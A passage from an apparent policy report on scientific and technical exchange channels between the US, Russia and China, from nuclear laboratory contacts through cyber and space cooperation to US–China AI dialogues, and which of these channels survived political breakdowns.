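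In July 1994 the State Department authorised regular exchanges with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Hecker had hoped for joint research in basic science, and eventually on weapons safety, but the department at first allowed exchanges only on arms control and nonproliferation. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) lists six government bodies that supervised the American side. Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, adds that no money went to China, whereas the Russian programme had sent money to Russia.

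The two sides held five large workshops in the first two years. For one on export controls in August 1997, 18 Chinese weapons scientists traveled 28 hours to Beijing to learn how American laboratories advise their government on which goods to restrict. One of them concluded that the Chinese government would have to listen to its own weapons experts in the same way. The government issued new rules on nuclear exports that same week, but it had presumably written them before the workshop.

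The Chinese side also turned down some proposals. The Americans suggested recording the seismic waves from mining blasts in both countries to help test-ban monitors recognise such blasts. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help others work out the yields of past explosions. The dispute over Soviet yields had shown that this fear was reasonable.

The main project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998. The Chinese supplied a vault, nuclear material and instruments to measure it, and the Americans supplied alarms, a computer to control entry, and software to account for the material. Chinese officials could see how the parts worked together. The project was closer to an equipment fair than to the joint research Hecker had wanted, but it was meant to lead to installations at working nuclear sites.

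### The Cox Report

In 1998 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had information on seven American warheads, including details of the W88, a modern submarine-launched warhead.

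The committee concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons and could use elements of it in its next generation of missiles. It also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without proper controls.

An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and saw no effect yet on the forces China had deployed. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report more severely, writing that "some important and relevant facts are wrong" and calling several of its conclusions unwarranted. Hecker,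 who cites both assessments in defence of the exchanges, later joined the same Stanford centre as these scholars.

The case against the exchanges was much weaker. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a technical rebuttal in the Energy Department's archive, maintains that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. The workshops also cannot have been the source of China's W88 information, because China had it by 1995 and the workshops began in 1996. The dates do not rule out the earlier visits, which had been going on since 1978. Investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

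Critics can find a better argument in Hecker's own account. He believes that Chinese visitors were more interested in how Americans organised a weapons laboratory than in particular secrets. China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines, with large experimental facilities and powerful computers. If he is right, legal visits may have strengthened a rival's weapons programme, and controls on classified information would not have prevented this. Hecker still thinks the exchange was worthwhile, because the Americans got a rare view of a closed establishment and a chance to improve its security. The Jeremiah panel also pointed to the potential value of laboratory contacts and asked for a separate assessment of them.

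The exchanges stopped in 1999. American agencies strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, a Chinese general demanded a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The general refused to compromise because many Chinese had believed the Cox Report, and China's weapons pioneers felt that it had made them look like thieves.

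Cooperation resumed with China's civilian institutes, which helped secure radioactive material near the 2008 Olympic venues. Hecker writes both that this work greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites and that nobody is sure how much of it the weapons complex adopted. The second statement seems safer, since the Americans had lost direct contact with that complex. Chinese weapons scientists continued to work with their Russian counterparts, mostly on weapons-related science. In 2014, the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging Washington to resume the exchanges, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

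### The academies keep talking

CISAC, the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, had opened its own talks with Chinese scientists in May 1988. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) describes how its chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, arrived in Beijing without knowing whom he would meet. Several of the Chinese participants worked on nuclear weapons, and when Panofsky saw the names, he called them "a somewhat frightening list" in his diary. The Chinese participants later met CISAC as the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control.

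The National Academies state that the talks have run since 1988, and a page from their website saved in January 2017 gives the same date. Neither source lists individual meetings, so the talks may have paused after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. That crackdown delayed the Lop Nur visit by a year. The evidence that the talks continued in 1999 is better. Hecker reports that the weapons academy kept meeting CISAC through the Chinese Scientists Group after breaking with the American laboratories.

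The clearest product of the talks is an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, which the academies published in 2008. These terms are difficult to translate. The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, can also mean forcing an opponent to act, so an American who hears a Chinese official endorse "deterrence" may misunderstand him. The two groups are now preparing a second glossary on cybersecurity. According to the National Academies' *An English-Chinese Chinese-English Glossary of Cybersecurity Terms*, a working group from each side helps to choose the terms and agree on definitions, and reviewers check the result.

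Santoro (2022) points out in *US China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the United States and China had never had an official dialogue dedicated to strategic nuclear issues, and that experts had done most of the talking.

Wang suggests that the CISAC talks may have helped persuade China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and sign the test ban in 1996. Hecker's account gives reason to doubt that the talks influenced the decision to sign the test ban. In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist told him that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests, which it then carried out. The needs of the weapons programme explain the timing, though the talks may still have made the idea of signing more familiar.

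### Equipment and talk compared

| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia laboratories, 1992–2014 | About two decades, but most work stopped in the break of 2014 | Yes: both governments approved the work | Systems to guard and measure nuclear material | Probable: better security in the 1990s than Russia would have had alone |
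| Neff's uranium proposal, 1991 | Not tested by a breakdown | Yes, to Mikhailov in person | A method of disposal that both governments adopted | Strong: 500 tons of weapons uranium became fuel |
| US–China laboratories, 1995–1999 | No | Yes, through close official supervision | A demonstration of safeguards | Some at civilian sites; unknown at weapons sites |
| CISAC and the Chinese Scientists Group, from 1988 | Yes after 1999; uncertain after June 1989 | Likely: weapons scientists took part | A glossary, with no official use shown | Claimed for two treaties, not shown |

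Joint work with equipment ended sooner than talk in both countries. The academies still listed their dialogue with Russian scientists in 2017, after most of the laboratory work had stopped. One might also expect joint work to achieve more than talk and attract more suspicion.

The expectation about results is only partly right. Installing alarms on Russian vaults took more than talk, and a glossary is a modest result for twenty years of meetings. But the uranium purchase, which did more than any of the other channels, began with a conversation between two people at a workshop, although producing the fuel then required a government contract.

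Suspicion seems to have depended more on the partner than on the equipment. The programme with Russia went further into weapons science than the one with China and lasted about four times as long. Russian designers had little to gain from American secrets, since the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests to America's 1,054. China had carried out only about 45 and had far more to learn, so members of Congress readily believed that it was there to steal secrets.

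The Energy Department's name also became an obstacle. Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and, as a professor there, could meet Chinese weapons scientists whose institute could not meet with Los Alamos. For more than a decade he held workshops with them on nuclear terrorism and the security of nuclear material, subjects close to those of the cancelled programme.

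## What survived the break with Russia, 2014–2026

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 ended most joint work between the weapons laboratories but left many other channels open. NASA suspended most of its contacts with Russia that April but exempted the International Space Station. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 affected far more channels. By the end of March, the Arctic Council, the physics laboratory CERN, a global association of computer-security teams and the White House had paused or cut their dealings with Russia, while the space station and a United Nations working group carried on. Because they all faced the same shock, comparing them should help explain why some channels last.

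By 2026 official relations between Washington and Moscow had recovered in some areas and worsened in others. In February the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts after a meeting in Abu Dhabi (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May a Russian deputy foreign minister called the dialogue on nuclear arms "closed" (Aris, 2026, *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*). A month later his ministry said the hotlines between the two countries were still working.

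### Space, physics and the Arctic

Cooperation on the space station never paused. Under the station's treaty, either government could leave with a year's notice, but neither could easily run the station alone. Thin air slows the station, so engines have to push it back up from time to time, and in 2022 Russian engines did nearly all of this. The American side supplied most of the electricity and the heavy gyroscopes that hold the station steady without burning fuel. When the gyroscopes reach their limit, Russian thrusters help to reset them.

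In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members to the International Space Station, seat for seat and without payment. That same month the head of Roscosmos announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028. The station has since become less dependent on Russia, as American cargo ships have also raised its orbit.

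CERN, near Geneva, worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes how the laboratory ended its cooperation with Russia in stages. On 8 March 2022 its Council, made up of government representatives, suspended Russia's observer status. CERN also stopped exchanging money, equipment and staff with Russian institutes, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In 2023 the experimental teams stopped naming Russian institutes on their papers.

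CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia was easy to end, because such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire (CERN, 2023). In December 2023 the CERN Council decided to give notice, and cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) reported that about 500 scientists stood to lose their place. According to Meduza (2024), CERN wrote to Russian participants three days after the vote that any contract running past the November date would end automatically. The rule depended on a scientist's employer, so a Russian physicist with a post at a French or American university could stay.

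The CERN Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. Russia hosts the institute and pays most of its budget, but it is an international organisation with other member states. The Council considered its agreement separately and kept it. CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (June 2022) shows that the decision required only a simple majority of the states voting. The restrictions of March 2022 still apply to Dubna, according to CERN's notice for affected staff, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, so the link is narrower than it was before the war.

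Other scientific bodies moved faster. Russia is a shareholder in the company building FAIR, a particle accelerator in Germany. On 17 March 2022 the other European shareholders froze all activities with Russia, although they admitted that the cooperation was "fundamentally in the interests of all sides" (FAIR, 2022). ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian Academy of Sciences. ALLEA's statement makes no exception like the one the American academy made for arms control in its 1980 boycott.

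The Arctic Council depends on Russia because about half of the Arctic coastline is Russian. Its eight member states and six Indigenous organisations do most of their work in six working groups, on subjects such as pollution and wildlife. Russia held the chair in 2022, so officials would have had to travel there for meetings. On 3 March the other seven states condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and paused their participation, but insisted that the council had enduring value (Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Arctic Council Cooperation following Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, 2022).

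An Arctic expert pointed out to Global News that nobody had left the Arctic Council or expelled Russia from it. The outlet also reported that two days before the pause, RAIPON, which represents Russia's Indigenous peoples on the council, sent President Putin a letter supporting his actions. A Canadian historian thought the Kremlin had written it. If he was right, the Russian state was dictating what a formally independent participant said, much as the Communist Party had once tried to do with Soviet scientists at Pugwash.

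On 8 June 2022 the seven Arctic Council states other than Russia resumed some of the work. The *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation* (Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2022) limited this to projects without Russian participation. The council decides by consensus, so new projects would have needed Russia's consent, but all eight states had already approved these in May 2021. Norway took over the chair in May 2023 and negotiated a fuller return. That year the working groups began taking written decisions with Russia included, and in February 2024 the members agreed to resume official working-group meetings online. Scientists from all eight states could then work in the same group, although field research on Russian territory remained very difficult for Westerners.

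### Nine months of talks about ransomware

Cyber security is the closest of these subjects to AI. Both involve software that a state can use against its rivals, and in both it can be hard to tell an accident from an attack, or a criminal from a government. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to warn each other about computer incidents and set up a working group, which lapsed after Russia annexed Crimea. Shakirov writes in *Mutual Warning* that talks stayed frozen throughout Donald Trump's first term because Russian interference in American elections had made the subject toxic in Washington.

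In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast. They used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. American officials said the attackers were probably in Russia but that they did not believe the Russian government was involved. This gave the two governments something to cooperate on. When Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June, they set up an expert group under Russia's Security Council and the US National Security Council. Oleg Khramov led the Russian side and Anne Neuberger the American side, and both brought diplomats and law-enforcement officials. By the middle of July the group had met online four times.

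The Americans wanted Russia to arrest ransomware gangs, while the Russians wanted a wider discussion that included attacks on the computers that control armed forces. American intelligence agencies had to debate which details about suspects they could safely hand over, and Russian police complained that they received too little information. Khramov suspected that the White House mainly wanted to tell voters it had forced Russia to act.

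Even so, the group got results. By September 2021 the two countries were again helping each other with criminal cases under a 1999 treaty that had been practically frozen for years. According to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, files that then arrived from the United States enabled Russian police to move against several gangs. On 14 January 2022 Russia announced the arrest of 14 members of one of them, REvil, which had attacked the meat company JBS and the software firm Kaseya.

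In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), the American official credited the arrests to Biden's diplomacy and to the information the group had shared. The official said one of the men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Governments rarely confirm on the same day that they got what they wanted from a channel, and Russian sources agree that American information led to the arrests. By the standards applied to earlier cases, this is good evidence of an effect on policy.

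Russia's motive for the arrests is less certain. Both governments benefited from presenting them as a success. Russian troops were already gathering around Ukraine, and Moscow may have wanted to remind Washington of what it could lose. The official said the arrests were unrelated to Ukraine but declined to speak for the Kremlin's motives. Shakirov writes that by the summer of 2022, security experts had seen REvil resume its attacks on a smaller scale, although the arrested men were still in custody.

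Russia then proposed joint measures to protect critical infrastructure, but after the invasion the White House did not respond. Khramov announced on 7 April 2022 that the Americans had closed the channel (TASS, *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). In a later interview, he said the Americans had withdrawn from the group in March (TASS, *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*). The talks had lasted nine months. Nobody disputes that they ended, but the exact date depends on Khramov's account.

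Unofficial contacts did not fill the gap. Shakirov reports that a long-running Russian forum on information security, founded as a meeting place with the West, had one American speaker in 2022. This counts against the idea that expert networks survive when official groups do not. But it is only one conference, and Americans who would not speak publicly in Russia might still have corresponded with colleagues there.

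In December 2025, Khramov said Russia was willing to resume the cooperation if Washington was (TASS, *Russia ready to resume cooperation with US on cybersecurity*, 2025). Some contact had returned by the following summer, but between police forces. Antipov (2026), in *Вашингтон, Москва и Пекин создают союз и выступают против глобальных криминальных сетей*, relayed a Reuters report that the FBI had been quietly working with Russian police on organised crime for months and that its director planned to visit Russia in October. He said exchanges of this kind with Russia and China were limited to specific criminal cases. Critics inside the American government feared the visits would help foreign spies, the same objection others had raised to the laboratory exchanges with China.

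### Incident responders and the United Nations

When a company, bank or ministry discovers a break-in, an incident response team works out how the attackers got in and removes them. The same attackers often hit several countries, so these teams warn each other. More than 700 teams belong to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Members get training and prompt information about new threats and malicious software, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*The Ministry of Defence's Cyber Incident Response Center is now a member*).

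FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, including a team at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky objected in *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022) that the decision damaged trust between experts who had always worked together impartially. The company had a commercial interest in staying, but its concern is reasonable because malicious software spreads across borders. FIRST is incorporated in the United States and has to obey American sanctions. It told Kaspersky that the suspension was temporary, but there is no public sign that it has readmitted the Russian teams.

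Russia and the West kept meeting at the United Nations throughout. In 2018 Russia and the United States backed rival groups on the rules for state behaviour in cyberspace, and in 2021, to general surprise, both groups reached consensus. A new working group, open to all member states and with a General Assembly mandate until 2025, agreed on an interim report in July 2022, five months into the war. Shakirov credits the dozens of other countries that wanted results and would not let the dispute between Russia and the United States decide the outcome.

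The quarrel continued inside the group. Russia and the United States sponsored their first joint resolution on the subject in the autumn of 2021, but a year later they were supporting competing texts again. Members still adopted a final report by consensus when the group's mandate ran out in 2025. In the report (United Nations, 2025), they called the geopolitical environment "very challenging" and reaffirmed the value of a forum open to every state. They also agreed on a single permanent successor, which held its first full session in New York in July 2026. According to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), the discussion there concentrated on the threats that states see in information technology.

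Russian officials now treat this forum as their main link with the West on the subject. Колиниченко (2026), in *МИД*, quoted the diplomat Ernest Chernukhin in late November 2026 as saying that Russia had never broken off contact and that it meets all states regularly in the UN's groups. He added that Moscow and Washington were close on some points. A session of nearly two hundred states offers much more limited contact than the 2021 expert group, in which a few officials discussed particular suspects.

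### A telephone book for cyber incidents

The working group's main practical product is a directory of people to contact in an emergency. *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that earlier groups of government experts had recommended one in 2013 and 2015. The working group agreed to set it up in 2022. On 8 January 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs invited states to nominate their contacts, and 92 had done so by 9 May, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). By February 2025, 116 states had done so, or 60 per cent of the UN's members.

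Each state can name diplomatic contacts, usually foreign ministry officials, and technical contacts, usually members of the national incident response team. Suppose hospitals in one country lose the use of their computers in an attack from servers in another. The first country's technical contact can look up a counterpart in the second, send the servers' addresses and ask for help shutting them down. If the attack looks like the work of the other government, a diplomat can ask that government's diplomatic contact for an explanation before anyone retaliates. The UN office keeps the list up to date but does not pass on messages, and states do not have to answer them.

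Such a list goes out of date quickly because officials change jobs. UNIDIR (2023) studied existing regional directories and advised the organisations that run them to ask for updates regularly. It also found that a few of these organisations send "pings", test messages that measure how long a contact takes to respond. The UN planned its first ping for 10 June 2024, and most of the contacts took part, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. A ping confirms that the address works and that somebody reads the messages. It cannot show whether that person would have the authority to answer truthfully in a crisis, and tests of the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 will have the same limitation.

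An exercise with an invented incident can show more. Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals* suggested holding the first one at the end of 2023 or early in 2024, but the UN scheduled it for March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). States also discussed standard message forms. Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Slovakia suggested what they should contain, and the chair stressed that using them would be voluntary, according to Digital Watch's summary of another part of the debate, also titled *Agenda item 5*.

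There is no public record of two hostile states using the directory in a real incident. They may have done so privately, since governments seldom want to publicise a break-in, or it may never have happened. A ministry that distrusts Moscow may see little point in asking it for help, while states that trust each other probably already had each other's contact details. The directory is most likely to be useful between states that are neither friends nor enemies and have had little contact.

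### Why some channels lasted

Physical dependence protected the space station better than anything else protected the other channels, but the dependence has to be urgent. The European partners in FAIR said that working with Russia was in everyone's interest, yet they could freeze that work while the accelerator was still under construction. A space station, by contrast, needs its engines every few weeks or months. A channel can also be useful without either side depending on it. In January 2022 the White House praised the ransomware group for the arrests, but by Khramov's account it left the group two months later. It lost a source of help against criminals, but leaving caused no immediate breakdown.

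The legal form of a channel mostly affected how a government could leave it. CERN's agreement with Russia had an expiry date, so governments that wanted to end it only had to give notice. The ransomware group had no treaty, so one government could close it without consulting anyone. Dubna's separate legal identity gave CERN's members a reason to treat it differently from other institutes in Russia. CERN's different treatment of Dubna and those institutes is probably the best comparison available, because the same Council was judging similar physics during the same war. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some members may have kept ties with Dubna for diplomatic reasons and found the legal argument convenient.

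Whether a channel survives seems to depend more on how many interested members are outside the dispute than on its voting rule. The Arctic Council's consensus rule let Russia veto its own expulsion, but the other seven states could stop attending. The UN group also worked by consensus, but well over a hundred of its members were not party to the dispute. If the Western states had walked out, the others would have kept writing rules with Russia. Sweden and other states outside the Cold War rivalry similarly kept the seismologists' group in Geneva working in the early 1980s.

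Sanctions can end a technical channel even when its members want to keep it, as seems to have happened in part at FIRST. But governments make exceptions for what they need. When the United States restricted exports to Russia in February 2022, it continued to allow cooperation in civil space. Sanctions may therefore reflect a government's priorities more than anything about the channel, and the bodies most at risk are those that no government has thought to exempt.

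Publicity made cooperation politically harder. Physicists' papers listed Russian institutes by name, and at an Arctic Council meeting in Russia, Western officials would have been photographed with their hosts. The FBI and the Russian police could cooperate in 2026 partly because they kept quiet about it for months. But cooperation on the International Space Station survived even though it is more famous than any of these, so governments will accept the embarrassment if they need the channel enough.

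These factors overlap, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. Urgent dependence, a treaty and an exemption from sanctions all applied to the station, so nobody can tell how it would have fared with only one of them.

| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Yes | Yes, between the two space agencies | A working station | None shown outside space |
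| Arctic Council working groups | Partial: paused in March 2022, resumed without Russia in June, online with Russia from 2024 | Limited during the pause | Some projects continued, without Russian participation at first | None shown |
| CERN and Russian institutes | No: restricted from March 2022, ended in November 2024 | None shown | Joint physics until the end | None shown |
| CERN and Dubna | Yes, with restrictions | None shown | Joint physics | None shown |
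| US–Russia ransomware group, 2021–2022 | No: closed within weeks of the invasion | Yes, directly between the two security councils | Evidence for criminal cases | Strong but brief: the REvil arrests |
| FIRST and its Russian teams | No: suspended in March 2022 | Not applicable: teams exchange technical warnings | Shared data on threats until the suspension | None shown |
| UN working group and directory | Yes, with a permanent successor from 2025 | Yes, as an official forum | A directory with 116 states by February 2025 | None shown; no known use between rivals |

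## Unofficial and official US–China AI talks, 2019–2024

American and Chinese experts talked about AI for years before their governments did. They first discussed its risks in 2014, according to *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), from the Washington security think tank CNAS. The main unofficial series on AI and national security began in October 2019, but officials did not meet on the subject until May 2024. When relations broke down in August 2022, the only existing AI talks between the two countries were therefore unofficial.

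### Brookings and Tsinghua

The series grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. After a session on AI at the conference, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue, Xiao Qian recalled in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the American one. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, paid for the meetings.

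Fu expected AI to be used in weapons. In December 2020, the South China Morning Post reported that she had told a forum that experts considered this inevitable and wanted to find a suitable way to govern it.

More than thirty people attended a typical round. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, led the American delegation after leaving office. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels, several scholars of international relations and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified" among the Chinese members. Zhu Qichao, who led the Chinese team in 2022, worked at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. Both sides call the series Track 2, but with such members it comes close to Track 1.5.

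Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series at Brookings, thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. A country that believes its rival does not understand these failures and will deploy unsafe weapons has a reason to cut its own safety checks to keep up. A memo showing that the rival's experts understand the failures weakens that reason, although it cannot show that the rival's army will listen to them.

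Participants also worked through hypothetical crises, many of them designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. She wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The first scenarios were short, and some involved nuclear weapons. Later, when the group could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team in a simulated conventional war that an AI error threatened to escalate. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each feared most.

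The group spent much of the remaining time on terminology. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the Americans proposed 42, with 25 on both lists. In September 2023, according to CISS (2023), the group still planned to publish a joint glossary. But Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), published on 30 August 2024, was one of two parallel glossaries, each giving one team's definitions.

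This was less than the teams had planned, but separate definitions can still prevent mistakes. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), for instance, defines "weapons and equipment" to include weapons, weapon systems and other military technical equipment used in combat. An American who took the term to mean weapons alone would underestimate the scope of a Chinese proposal. The teams had also compared their ideas of "meaningful human control". Dong Ting of CISS said the aim was as much to learn why the definitions differed as to agree on one.

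The series published little else. It released preliminary findings in December 2020 and an interim report in April 2024. Members of both delegations also wrote essays for a collection on military AI, which includes Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

### The meetings in Thailand

Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, the same week as the first official AI talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is the fullest account and relies on two American participants. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who declined to be named.

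The former official said the Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, and the Americans used simulated cases to show why principles were not enough. In one case, a weapon from "Green-Land" hits an aircraft from "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot. Green-Land says its algorithm made a mistake. Blue-Land has no reason to believe this, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. Green-Land can make its claim credible only if it documented its safety tests beforehand and can show how it investigated the failure.

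The group worked on standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so the standards had to give each country some confidence in the other's inquiries. The group planned to discuss the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons next.

Two published texts probably come from this series. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is a draft that American, Chinese and other experts prepared over two years. Shanahan recalled that the participants were writing a code of this kind when he joined in about 2020. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that a similar group completed that December. One practice is for governments to consider standards for investigating "high consequence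 incidents", which matches what the Americans took to Thailand.

Most of the other practices are sensible engineering, such as testing a system in conditions close to those in which armies will use it, testing it again when those conditions change, and having a way to shut it down safely if it fails. The experts suggested that governments consider making some of the practices binding, but there is no public sign that either government has adopted the text.

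### After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

On 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight measures against the United States. It cancelled three military channels:

- talks between theatre commanders
- the annual talks on defence policy
- meetings on military safety at sea

It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs.

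In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend that a standing official channel on AI draw on the experience of the maritime meetings. They argue that regular meetings with a narrow scope can last. Yet a narrow scope did not protect the maritime meetings in 2022, when Beijing wanted to punish Washington and disrupting military channels was an obvious way to do it.

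The Brookings–Tsinghua series continued, with its sixth round online on 7 April 2022 (CISS, 2022) and its eighth in Milan on 29 September 2023 (CISS, 2023). The glossary group held its first two meetings in August and September 2023. The two presidents did not agree to restore military talks until 15 November 2023, so at least the 2023 meetings took place during the breakdown.

The talks did slow down. The first six rounds came about six months apart, but the next two took almost nine months each on average. After Milan, the group held three more rounds in little over a year. Both sides were used to meeting online, so travel restrictions cannot fully explain the delay. At the webinar, Xiao said new American sanctions made the dialogue harder. Dong added that discussing terms gave the two sides something to do when more substantial talks were difficult, which suggests the narrow task helped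 the series survive.

The paper on testing military AI took nearly two years of work before December 2024. If it came from the Thailand series, that group also kept working during part of the breakdown.

Sarah Beran told KPBS that Americans first tried out ideas for restoring military contacts in unofficial dialogues. She is still the only source for this claim, and she did not say which dialogues she meant, so her account is not evidence that the AI groups discussed those ideas.

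Biden and Xi also worked through official channels, meeting in Bali in November 2022 and telling their officials to resume talks. In *China US Focus Digest* (2022), Chen Dongxiao, president of a Shanghai institute for international studies, described the meeting and this instruction as catalysts for repairing relations. Military talks nevertheless remained suspended for another year, partly because Beijing would not let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, hold talks with his American counterpart while Li was under US sanctions. China dismissed Li in October 2023, three weeks before the summit that restored the talks. Unofficial dialogues may have helped settle the level and topics of the new meetings, as Beran says, but their effect on the timing is much less clear.

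### One meeting in Geneva

The November 2023 summit also produced an agreement to hold official talks on AI. The unnamed participant in the Thailand series thought the summit would probably not have produced a result on AI without Track 2, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. In February 2024, an article in China-US Focus likewise said unofficial dialogues had laid an important foundation.

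By then, however, neither government needed experts to draw its attention to AI. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and both countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain two weeks before the summit.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. According to Xu and Sun, the two governments had agreed to discuss their concerns and their domestic approaches to AI risk, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems.

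The two sides gave different accounts of the talks afterwards. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI by China and others (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). Beijing said its delegates had rebuked Washington for its "restrictions and pressure".

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) explains that China wanted relief from limits on its access to advanced chips, proposed joint research, and sought a larger role for the United Nations in writing the rules. The United States was unwilling to relax controls on technology with military uses. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the governments did not hold another before Biden's term ended. Xiao Qian (2026) noted in *Foreign Policy* that the two countries then went two years without a formal AI dialogue.

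Ryan Hass, who helps run the American side of the Brookings series, criticised the official effort more bluntly. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called it "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. Hass was not in the Geneva delegation, and organising unofficial talks may incline him to think officials unprepared, but the two governments' statements support his account.

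His criticism also raises the question of why his own series did not lead the two governments to agree on an agenda. By May 2024 its members had held nine rounds, had good access to both governments, and had published a list of topics for the officials, including military AI, threats to critical infrastructure, and faked videos. Their advice may not have reached the people who prepared the meeting, but it seems more likely that those people had other priorities, since China's main complaint was about chips, on which security experts had nothing to offer.

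### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Shanahan claims that this would not have been possible without years of quiet Track 2 talks, which is the strongest claim anyone has made for the unofficial AI dialogues.

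The best evidence for the value of the unofficial talks is that the experts reached understandings before the US and Chinese presidents did. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed the understandings reached in its series of talks. These can be compared with what the presidents said seven months later.

| Subject | Brookings, April 2024 | Biden and Xi, November 2024 |
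|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans must control the final decision to use them, and be responsible for it | Humans should control the decision to use them |
| Other weapons that use AI | Appropriate human oversight or control | Prudent and responsible development |
| International law | Attackers must distinguish military from civilian targets, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive | Nothing |
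| Terms | The two teams need a glossary | Nothing |

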